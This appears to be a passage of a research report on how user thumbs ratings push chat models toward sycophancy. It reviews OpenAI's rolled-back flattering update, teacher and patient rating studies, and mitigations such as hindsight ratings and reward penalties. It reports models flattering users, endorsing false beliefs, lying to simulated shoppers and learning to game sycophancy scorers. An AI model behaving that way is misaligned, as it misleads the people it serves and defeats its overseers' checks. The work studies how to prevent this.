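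The same caution applies to the most serious harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. HH was available for less than a week, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases. They show why excessive validation matters without establishing how much of it came from ratings.

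### Why users complained about a model that had tested well

Many users loudly rejected HH, which seems to conflict with the claim that users reward validation. They complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering and called them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

One explanation is that the test measured average preference, while the complaints came from people who preferred the old version. If 55% of users preferred HH, it would clearly win an A/B test, but 225 million of the 500 million weekly users would still prefer the old version. The reaction could look overwhelming even if only a tiny fraction of them complained. The *Times* describes the critics as OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not be typical.

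People may also tire of praise they enjoy at first. OpenAI said it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating of one pleasant reply doesn't measure how the user will feel after fifty of them. But the complaints began within a day or two, and users in the A/B test had been more likely to come back.

Public discussion may have made the flattery easier to recognize. Someone who is told their business idea is promising can't easily tell whether the praise is sincere. Once people had posted examples of ChatGPT praising ridiculous ideas, other users had reason to doubt the praise they had received. This would fit the experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies highly because they mistook them for honest ones.

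OpenAI didn't publish HH's post-release ratings, so it's unclear whether users in general turned against it. If its ratings stayed high while people complained, the critics were probably unusual. If its ratings fell, thumbs ratings can detect obvious flattery once people have learned to notice it. Either way, the complaints don't show that users would have noticed or disliked subtler validation, such as a calm endorsement of a mistaken belief about antibiotics.

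### GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavior problems block a launch even if the model's A/B results were good. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used those scores in training to reward the model for avoiding it.

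On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early tests with real users, the standard version gave 69% fewer sycophantic replies to free users and 75% fewer to paying ones.

The figures from real users are more convincing than the test scores, because training rewarded the model for scoring well on sycophancy and it may have learned to satisfy the scoring method specifically. The live results could have the same problem if OpenAI used a similar method to judge them. OpenAI called those results preliminary and didn't report how common sycophantic replies were originally. The reduction also doesn't show what caused the sycophancy, since a reward for avoiding it could offset a bias from ratings, annotators or the original training text.

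Some users complained to OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, so the company made it warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests. The post also expresses annoyance that "Great question!" was already appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

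If OpenAI's tests were accurate, a company can make a model sound friendlier without making it agree more. But some users who called GPT-5 cold may have wanted the validation back, and a friendlier tone wouldn't satisfy them. The complaints don't show which users wanted validation and which wanted only a friendlier tone.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT again to improve how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. This is a different measure from sycophancy, although validating a delusion would presumably worsen a model's score on both.

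OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. The same month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". That could help users who dislike flattery avoid it, but it also lets those who most want validation choose more of it.

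User preferences also influenced which GPT-5 model answered each message in ChatGPT. A router made that choice, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models and whether answers were correct. If users preferred the more agreeable model on some subject, the router could learn to choose it more often, even if neither model had changed. Measuring correctness would counter this on questions with a clear answer, but would help less with relationship advice.

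### What companies disclose now

As of 2026, it is unclear how much thumbs ratings affect the leading chat models. Company policies describe which conversations companies may train on, but seldom how they use the ratings in training.

OpenAI's policy lets it train on rated conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company published the training data summary that the EU's AI Act requires. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI may have used people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, but it doesn't mention ratings. Neither does the short description of training in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers only to information that users or human trainers "provide or generate", which could include ratings.

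Anthropic has similar terms, which also let it use rated conversations for research and to study user behavior. Its *Model Training Notice*, since replaced, listed conversations submitted as feedback as a source of training data. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also trained on other consumer conversations unless the user opts out. It may still process feedback from users who opt out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

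These rules could make the training data less representative. When users opt out, OpenAI and Anthropic can't train on most of their unrated conversations, but can still train on the ones those users rated. If those users mainly rate replies that please them, their influence on the model would come mostly from those replies.

Google discloses somewhat less about ratings. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists user chats and "human-preference data" but doesn't specify whether the preferences came from users or paid annotators. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms, Google's privacy notice for Gemini treats conversations and feedback as training data unless users opt out.

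Meta has published the most detail about how it uses reactions, but mostly in research papers such as those on the heart trial and its chat characters. Its general policies are less specific. *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that Meta would train on Europeans' interactions with Meta AI. A Meta page about training data lists "human ratings" among the labels it may include, which could again mean ratings from users, annotators or both.

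EU rules have so far done little to clarify this. The official form has questions about whether a company trained on user data and which products the data came from, but none about whether ratings served as a reward or how much they counted. Companies' answers are often vague. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 summaries from AI developers, mostly giving them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

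A company with permission to train on rated conversations can use them without rewarding its model for earning thumbs up. It might use a conversation with a thumbs down as a test case, or ask an annotator to write a better reply. To learn whether a current model has a problem like HH's, outsiders would need to know how much weight ratings had in training and in the choice of which version to release. They would also need to know how often the model endorses false beliefs compared with a version trained without ratings.

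## Immediate ratings against later outcomes

After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This assumes that people judge a reply more accurately once they have seen the results. Researchers can't test this with rating logs, because the logs don't record what happened after the rating. But universities and health services also collect ratings, and researchers have compared some of those with later exam results, prescriptions and deaths.

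### Students who rated their teachers

The strongest evidence comes from two universities that assigned students to teachers at random. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) analyzed the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exam. Each professor marked one exam question for all students, so a lenient professor couldn't inflate their own class's results. Students then had to take more advanced courses that built on calculus, even if they had done badly in it.

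Carrell and West measured how much each professor improved students' results in calculus and in later courses. Professors who improved calculus results more tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.36), while those who improved later results more tended to get lower ratings (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Professors saw the calculus exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some may have taught to it, which would raise scores without giving students a lasting understanding.

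Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found much the same at Bocconi University in Milan. They studied students who entered in 1998, when the university randomly reassigned students to classes for each compulsory course. Teachers whose effect on later grades was one standard deviation better got ratings about half a standard deviation lower. That difference would move a teacher with average ratings down to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam got higher ratings, even though students filled in the questionnaires before taking it.

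One objection is that students may work harder after a bad teacher to catch up, which would make the bad teacher look effective. Braga and colleagues checked this by controlling for students' earlier grades, and their estimates of each teacher's effect hardly changed.

Other results are less clear-cut. In an earlier version of their study, Carrell and West reported that ratings across all subjects were poor predictors of later achievement, a weaker finding than a negative correlation. Even a professor one standard deviation better than average raised later results by only 5% of a standard deviation. Both universities are also selective, so their students may rate teachers differently from other people. The safer conclusion is that end-of-course ratings are a poor guide to lasting learning and sometimes favor the wrong teacher.

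### When a better result takes more work

Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate how a course felt, including how hard they had to work. In their model, a teacher can coach students for the exam, which gives everyone the same grade for no effort, or teach for understanding, which makes the grade depend on effort. If *e* is a student's effort and η is their ability, their satisfaction is

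$$U=\text{grade}-\frac{e^2}{2\eta}.$$

Suppose coaching gets everyone 4 marks out of 10, while a demanding teacher's students earn one mark per unit of effort. With the demanding teacher, a student does best by matching effort to ability (*e* = η). A student with an ability of 10 gets 10 marks, but the effort reduces their satisfaction by 5, leaving 5, and they prefer the demanding teacher. A student with an ability of 6 gets 6 marks, and the effort reduces their satisfaction by 3, leaving 3. That student would rate the coach higher, despite earning two more marks from the demanding teacher.

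In line with the model, ratings at Bocconi matched teachers' measured effectiveness better in classes with more high-ability students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. This suggests that a rating of a whole term's teaching partly reflects how the student feels that day, though it doesn't show that effort matters.

Corrections can also create work that praise doesn't. A user who learns that their business plan counts the same revenue twice has to redo it, and might therefore rate the correction lower than praise, even if they accept it and end up with a better plan.

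### Five stars for antibiotics

Telemedicine provides a close parallel to the example of the person with a cold, because patients who see a doctor by video or phone often rate the visit straight afterwards. Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 such patients with respiratory infections. NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018) reports that 66% received antibiotics, but individual doctors' prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90%. Doctors who prescribed more tended to have more satisfied patients (a correlation of 0.41). No doctor in the lower half for prescribing reached the top quarter for satisfaction.

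CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a study of 12,842 children's visits. After adjustment for other differences, 93.4% of parents gave five stars when their child got an antibiotic, compared with 80.8% when the child got no medicine.

These studies included some infections that antibiotics can treat, such as strep throat, so some of the patients may have been rewarding good care. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, dealt with this by including only adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold, and leaving out anyone with another condition that might call for antibiotics. Patients rated about 70% of visits, a far higher share than chatbot users do:

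| What the patient received | Visits rated | Five stars | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another medicine, such as a cough suppressant | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |

Five-star ratings differed by only about five percentage points, but one-star ratings were 17 times as common without a prescription as with an antibiotic. A model trained to avoid thumbs down might learn more from those rare low ratings than from the high ones. Patients who got a different medicine were nearly as happy as those who got antibiotics, so a correction may get better ratings if it also offers help, such as a way to relieve the symptoms.

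Kambam and colleagues studied a company that trained its doctors to explain why antibiotics wouldn't help. These doctors prescribed far fewer antibiotics than doctors in earlier studies and still got high ratings. The training may have helped, but the study had no comparison group of untrained doctors, and it covered different illnesses and a later period than the earlier studies.

Unlike studies in which antibiotics raised satisfaction, *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* found that outpatients with coughs in several countries were no more satisfied overall when they got antibiotics. But patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied if they didn't get them. This suggests that patients rewarded doctors for giving them what they wanted, much as a user might reward a chat model for confirming what they already thought.

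Patients gave these ratings before they knew how the illness would turn out. In an earlier study also described in NEJM, patients who got antibiotics immediately were more likely to be very satisfied than those who got them later or not at all, although they recovered no better.

### Satisfaction and survival

A better-known medical study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), linked higher patient satisfaction to a higher risk of death. It used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their care and how well their doctors communicated, and it tracked deaths among 36,428 of them over an average of 3.9 years. After adjustment for age, income, health and other factors, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (plausible range 5% to 53%). The most satisfied quarter's health care also cost about 9% more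 the following year.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments they don't need, which can do harm. But sick people may also be more satisfied because doctors give them more time. The researchers tried to rule this out by excluding people who had both poor health and several chronic diseases, and the link between satisfaction and death became stronger.

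Hays (2015) questions this finding in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, pointing out that more than half the deaths came over two years after the survey, by which time many people's opinion of their care had changed. He also describes a reanalysis by Xu and colleagues that separated deaths that good care could have prevented from those it couldn't. Satisfaction was significantly linked only to the unpreventable deaths, which bad care can't easily explain. This result isn't decisive, because the estimated increases were similar, at 23% for preventable deaths and 26% for the others. The 23% figure is also very uncertain, since only about a fifth of the deaths were preventable.

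Fenton's team later repeated the study with 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for background factors such as age and income. A link appeared only among women, and only once they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were. One possible explanation is that some people answer every question favorably. They would overstate both the quality of their care and their health, so among people who reported the same health, the more satisfied ones might be sicker.

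Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, avoided this problem by measuring the care and the ratings in almost entirely different patients. For 100,743 primary care providers, they estimated how often patients got unnecessary care, such as scans for ordinary back pain. Patients of providers with more unnecessary care didn't give meaningfully higher ratings. Apart from waiting times, which were worse where unnecessary care was common, average ratings differed by at most 0.058 points on a ten-point scale. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* found that counties with lower-rated health facilities had higher death rates, which is the opposite of Fenton's result.

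The mortality studies are therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients harms them. The antibiotic studies are more relevant to chatbots, because patients rated a single visit in which a doctor granted or refused something many of them wanted. In the surveys, people rated months of care, including tests they may never have asked for. Similarly, a chat company could find that its ratings track quality well on average, even though users mark down the small share of replies that correct them.

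### Rating with hindsight

If people give misleading ratings because they don't yet know the outcome, one solution is to show them the outcome before they rate. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small open models to advise shoppers. The shopper wants a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one product or none.

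In the usual method, the rater judges the assistant straight after the conversation. In the hindsight method, a simulation first shows whether the chosen product has the feature. Liang and colleagues express the difference as two averages:

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, *U* is how well the shopper's choice turns out, and *b* is what the shopper believes after the conversation. *P* comes from a simulation that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. An assistant can raise *V*<sub>now</sub> by giving useful advice or by making the shopper too optimistic, but false optimism doesn't raise *V*<sub>later</sub>.

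For example, suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. None of the televisions has 8K. If the assistant says one does and the shopper is 90% sure it's true, they expect buying it to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. An honest assistant would lead them to buy nothing, for a value of 0. Immediate ratings therefore favor the lie, 0.8 to 0. Once the shopper knows the outcome, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0, so ratings based on the outcome favor the honest answer.

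Liang and colleagues found this pattern in training. They collected 10,000 training comparisons in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and chose between two assistants. When the shopper judged immediately, satisfaction rose but the real value of the advice fell below zero, so on average shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When the shopper judged with hindsight, both satisfaction and real value rose. Results were similar for assistants that recommended restaurants and courses.

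Liang and colleagues also tested the finished assistants in an online study. Participants made better choices with the hindsight-trained assistant and were more satisfied with it. This supports the method, but a model still produced the ratings used in training, so the study doesn't show whether real users would give useful ratings if a company asked them later.

The shoppers also lacked information but held no mistaken beliefs for the assistant to endorse or correct, so the experiment tests pleasing falsehoods in general.

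Simulated outcomes can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the assistant can't change the simulation's errors by persuading the shopper. That removes the incentive to mislead the rater, but the errors still affect training. If a simulation wrongly predicted that antibiotics would cure a cold, training would reward the model for recommending them.

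### Long-term satisfaction as a target

The easiest way for OpenAI to measure long-term satisfaction is to see whether people come back, but they may come back because they like being flattered. In all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies raised people's wish to return by more points than they raised quality ratings. Checking return rates wouldn't have led OpenAI to stop the flattering GPT-4o update, since users in its A/B test were more likely to come back daily.

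Fenton and colleagues cite research that found satisfied patients are also more loyal to their doctors, just as Meta's users were more likely to return if they gave more hearts. But if the same pleasant experience causes both the high ratings and the return visits, people's return doesn't confirm that they got good advice. Good advice can even reduce use, because someone who learns that their cold will pass by itself has no reason to ask again.

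A company could also ask users every few months how satisfied they are. It might learn that they have grown tired of flattery, but it wouldn't learn which replies had been wrong. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, so users may also take a long time to tire of flattery.

The most useful approach would be to ask users about a specific reply after they have had time to act on it. For example, a week after helping someone write to their landlord, the product could ask how it went. The company would need to link the answer to the original conversation, so it would have to keep that link longer than some privacy policies allow.

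A follow-up question would also have to reach people who had stopped using the product. Suppose 1,000 users followed some advice, and it worked for 600 and failed for 400. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second still use the product a month later, a question inside the app would reach 360 people for whom the advice worked and 120 for whom it failed. If everyone answered accurately, 75% of the answers would be positive, although the advice worked for only 60% of users. Emailing a random sample of all 1,000 users would help if those who had left were willing to reply.

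Some companies may be able to measure later outcomes without asking users. As far as Liang and colleagues know, companies train shopping assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, on how satisfied people are with the conversation. But a shop can also see whether customers return the product, and a coding assistant can often check whether the program runs. Such records have gaps too, since many people keep products they don't like, but they don't depend on the user's mood or on who chooses to respond.

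### Which mistakes come to light

Asking later helps only if the user finds out that the reply was wrong and connects the bad result to it. Common uses of chatbots differ a lot in this respect:

| Use | What the user sees later | Would a later rating help? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes | An error, often within minutes | Yes, though an immediate rating may already reflect it |
| Code with a security flaw | Usually nothing until someone exploits it | Rarely |
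| Shopping advice | The product | Yes, after delivery |
| A message to a friend | The friend's reaction | Sometimes, but the user may blame the friend |
| A business plan | Sales, months or years later | A little, because luck and competitors also affect sales |
| Antibiotics for a cold | Recovery, with or without the pills | Probably not |
| A false belief nobody checks | Nothing | No |

The Claude.ai logs fit this pattern because users gave low ratings when they regretted something they had done, but not when they had adopted a false belief.

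Later outcomes can be especially misleading for medical advice, because people often get better whatever they do. If a chat model endorses taking antibiotics, a user who takes them and recovers will conclude that the advice was good. If it corrects the user and they skip the pills, they also recover. Asking for ratings later might therefore help by raising the ratings of corrections, but the recoveries would also seem to confirm the endorsements.

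Personal advice can help cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Suppose a user suspects that a friend dislikes them, and the model agrees. If the user then becomes distant, the friend may do the same, and the user will take this as proof that the model was right. The user never sees how the friend would have responded to a warmer message.

Even a visible failure doesn't always lower the rating. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, some students who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. A follow-up question would work better if the product also showed the user what had gone wrong, for instance by displaying the bug next to the reply that missed it.

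But many users don't need to discover the error for delayed ratings to make a difference. In the rough conversion of the live chats about personal conflicts, 88% of users would give the sycophantic reply a thumbs up, compared with 80% for the disapproving one. If a share *d* of those 88% later discover that the reply was wrong and change their rating, the figure becomes

$$0.88\times(1-d).$$

This drops to 80% once *d* reaches about 9%, assuming ratings of the disapproving reply don't change. If only half the people who discover the mistake blame the reply, 18% would have to discover it. These shares seem plausible for code and shopping, but not for a belief that nobody checks.

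It is unclear whether training an assistant on visible mistakes would also reduce hidden ones, but Liang and colleagues found some evidence that it might. They trained one assistant only on hindsight ratings of shopping conversations, and it also improved on general tests of truthfulness, made-up information and sycophancy. An assistant trained on immediate ratings of the same kind of conversations did worse on those tests than it had before training.

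But the simulation by Williams and colleagues shows that a model can learn to treat different kinds of conversation differently. If a company used delayed ratings for code and immediate ones for everything else, its model might become honest about bugs while still endorsing users' mistaken beliefs. To check, the company could train one version on delayed ratings of code and shopping advice, and another on immediate ratings of the same conversations. It could then compare how often each version endorses false beliefs about subjects such as history, where users would probably never discover the mistake.

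## Removing the reward for agreement before training

Delayed ratings help only with mistakes that users eventually discover, and reweighting ratings to account for who gives them doesn't change what those people like. If users prefer agreement, a company that wants to train on their ratings has to correct for that preference. It can adjust the reward it computes from the ratings, or it can stop using ratings as a reward and use them to look for faults.

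### Subtracting the extra reward

The most direct correction is to work out how much extra reward agreement earns and take it away. Shapira and colleagues, who analyzed how training amplifies agreement, also derived how much to subtract. With *g* again 1 for a reply that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,g(x,y).$$

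The smallest penalty that stops training from raising the endorsement rate is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> over the base policy's endorsements and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the same average over its corrections.

Suppose every endorsement scores 0.1 too high and scores otherwise vary in the same way for endorsements and corrections. Then *m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub> is *e*<sup>0.1β</sup>, and dividing its logarithm, 0.1β, by β gives a penalty of 0.1 for any β. In the earlier example, this extra reward raised the endorsement rate from 30% to 54% when β was 10. With the penalty, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by *e*<sup>10 × (0.1 − 0.1)</sup>, which is 1, so the rate stays at 30%.

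The right penalty can differ from the average gap. In the earlier case where one endorsement in 20 scored very highly, endorsements averaged 0.45 less than corrections. The formula gives no penalty when β is 1, but when β is 10 it gives a penalty of about 0.2, because strong training would favor those few high-scoring endorsements.

Many policies would keep the rate at 30%, including one that ignores the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of these, theirs is the closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to a reply. The penalty makes every endorsement less likely by the same factor, so it doesn't change the relative odds of any two endorsements or any two corrections. A model that learned to write clearly from the ratings would still do so.

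Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps only the average rate of endorsement steady. Suppose the model endorses each of two false beliefs 30% of the time, and the agreement gap is 0 for the first and 0.2 for the second. With β = 10, a shared penalty of 0.12 keeps the average at 30%, but the first rate falls to 11% and the second rises to 49%.

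Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* sampling. The method needs a reliable agreement detector and labels showing which beliefs are false. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses, for example by mentioning only the people who felt better after taking antibiotics.

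Keeping the original rate is also a modest goal, because models can agree too much even before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Models trained on example conversations, but not yet on preferences, gave up correct answers roughly 50% to 60% of the time when challenged. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

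That preference training used pairs of replies, so a thumbs reward could still do more damage. But the study suggests that a model can remain quite sycophantic even if its reward is unbiased. A company could lower the rate with a larger penalty. In the example, lowering it from 30% to 5% would take a penalty of about 0.31.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the reward model's preference for agreement by finding a direction in its internal activations that tracks agreement with the user and deleting it. The technique reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but it couldn't reduce support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for their right ones or causing other problems.

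### Comparing replies with and without the user's opinion

A model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer whatever the user's view. Researchers can check this with matched prompts, which differ only in the view the user states. If the substance of the reply changes, the stated view is the likely cause.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into a reward. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 behaviors that a judge model can score, and used a weighted sum of the scores for 89 of them as the reward. To score sycophancy, the judge compares a reply with new replies to the same prompt after the user's opinion has been removed from it.

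Because sycophancy has its own weight, the researchers could see whether it raised the reward. They had set the initial weights by asking each of three models to rank replies according to the constitution. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

Gaebler and colleagues then added a sycophancy penalty to the reward, used the new reward to pick the best of several replies to each prompt, and trained the models on those picks. To test the result, they asked each model to rate a text out of five after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for written arguments, although the training covered poems and math solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly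 because the judge sometimes gave the more sycophantic reply a lower sycophancy score.

Nobody has to know whether a poem is good to use this method, but it requires extra replies to every prompt. Gaebler and colleagues didn't apply it to users' ratings. A company could add a predicted thumbs rating to the weighted sum, but that might bring back some of the reward for agreement.

Matched prompts can also correct the thumbs reward model directly. A log contains each reply only alongside the view that its own user held, so the company would have to write the matching prompt. Suppose the reward model scores an explanation that antibiotics don't act on viruses at 0.7 when the user doubts the pills and 0.5 when the user expects them to work. The explanation is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference of 0.2 comes from the user's view. Adding the square of that difference to the training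 loss would teach the reward model to ignore it:

$$\bigl(r(x_{\text{doubts}},y)-r(x_{\text{expects}},y)\bigr)^2.$$

Several teams have developed reward models meant to ignore misleading cues such as agreement, but most of the evidence comes from biases that the researchers planted. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred reply in 80% of training examples where the user's opinion was correct. An ordinary reward model's results were then off by more than 0.15 in some cases when the test data differed from the training data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) used a partly artificial set of 1,727 examples. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports better resistance to flattering but wrong replies.

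A fixed phrase is much easier to ignore than agreement in a real log, which varies in wording and often comes with warmth. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that separating relevant from irrelevant features made rewards less sensitive to sycophancy in open-ended dialogue. None of these results shows how well the methods would work on thumbs ratings.

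A company can also leave the reward alone and train the chat model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt includes the user's view. Researchers call this consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that it made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. The method trains the model on its own replies, so it doesn't need new human judgements.

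The improvement may be narrow, though. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the method on two small models. In training, the user's suggested answer always came before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A user who adds "I think it's B" after the question could therefore still sway a model trained with either version.

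### Limiting what a rating can buy

A simpler safeguard is to limit how much a good rating can add to the total reward. If the reward model predicts the probability of a thumbs up, its score lies between 0 and 1, so with a weight of 0.1 it can shift the comparison between two replies by at most 0.1. An accurate correction that leads by 0.2 on the main reward would stay ahead however much users disliked it. The limit doesn't help when the main reward doesn't favor the correction, and it also reduces any useful influence ratings have.

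Han and colleagues at Meta suggest counting the predicted rating only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. They proposed this to stop their model from saying goodbye too often, and left testing it to future work. The same rule could include an accuracy check. The table uses invented scores for three replies to the user who expects antibiotics to cure a cold, with a weight of 1 on the rating:

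| Reply | Main reward | Predicted rating | Passes accuracy check | Total if the rating always counts | Total if it counts only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | No | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Vaguely suggests asking the doctor | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Clearly corrects the belief | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The check eliminates the endorsement, but the vague reply still scores higher than the clear correction because it contains nothing false and users like it better. A check therefore needs to test whether the reply addressed the mistake, as well as whether it avoided making one. Lowering the weight also helps. With a weight of 0.3 and the same check, the clear correction would score 0.88 and the vague reply 0.84.

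The rating's contribution must also never be negative. Otherwise, failing the check could raise the total for a reply that users would dislike. If the helpfulness score comes from annotators who themselves prefer agreement, using it as the check would let some of the same bias through.

### Using thumbs down to find faults

A company can instead use ratings to find replies worth investigating. It could sample thumbs-down replies and ask a checker to separate real errors from accurate answers the user didn't want to hear. The checker shouldn't see the rating or the user's objection, since either could influence the verdict. For each error, someone could write a better reply for the model to learn from, and the accurate but unwelcome answers could become examples of good behavior. Anthropic's stress test of newer models drew on thumbs feedback in a similar way.

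This approach is weak because users rarely report agreement they enjoyed. Suppose users with mistaken beliefs rate 5,000 endorsements and 5,000 corrections, and give a thumbs up to 88% of the endorsements and 80% of the corrections, as in the rough conversion of the live-chat experiment. The other 600 endorsements and 1,000 corrections would get a thumbs down. A good checker would catch the 600 errors and stop the 1,000 corrections from counting against the model, but would never review the 4,400 endorsements that got a thumbs up. To find such errors, the company would also have to check a random sample of thumbs-up replies, ideally from conversations in which the user stated a belief.

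Removing false endorsements from the training data may not be enough either. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always supplied the right answer and the model confirmed it. Every example was accurate, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Chat logs in which most users are right could have the same effect unless the company adds enough examples of the model correcting users' mistakes.

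### Learning from what users write next

Users' follow-up messages are another source of feedback. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on these messages from the WildChat log. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sort follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, pointing out an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They told it to choose "neutral" when the evidence was weak. They then relabeled about 12,310 neutral messages as positive because they closely resembled a positive message within two turns of the same conversation. They dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

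The team also looked for unjustified complaints. When a user objected to a refusal, the team used gpt-oss-120b to judge whether the refusal was right, and corrected about 572 labels as a result.

The reward model learned the four remaining levels as ranks from 1 to 4. For each reply it estimates the probability that the rank *k* is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them up:

$$R=1+P(k>1)+P(k>2)+P(k>3).$$

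If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6.

The larger of two versions scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose a factual reply regardless of style or length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a broader test, the larger version scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight conventional models. Training Llama-3.1-8B with it raised the model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for training with a conventional reward model. Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from more users, which supports limiting the influence of frequent raters.

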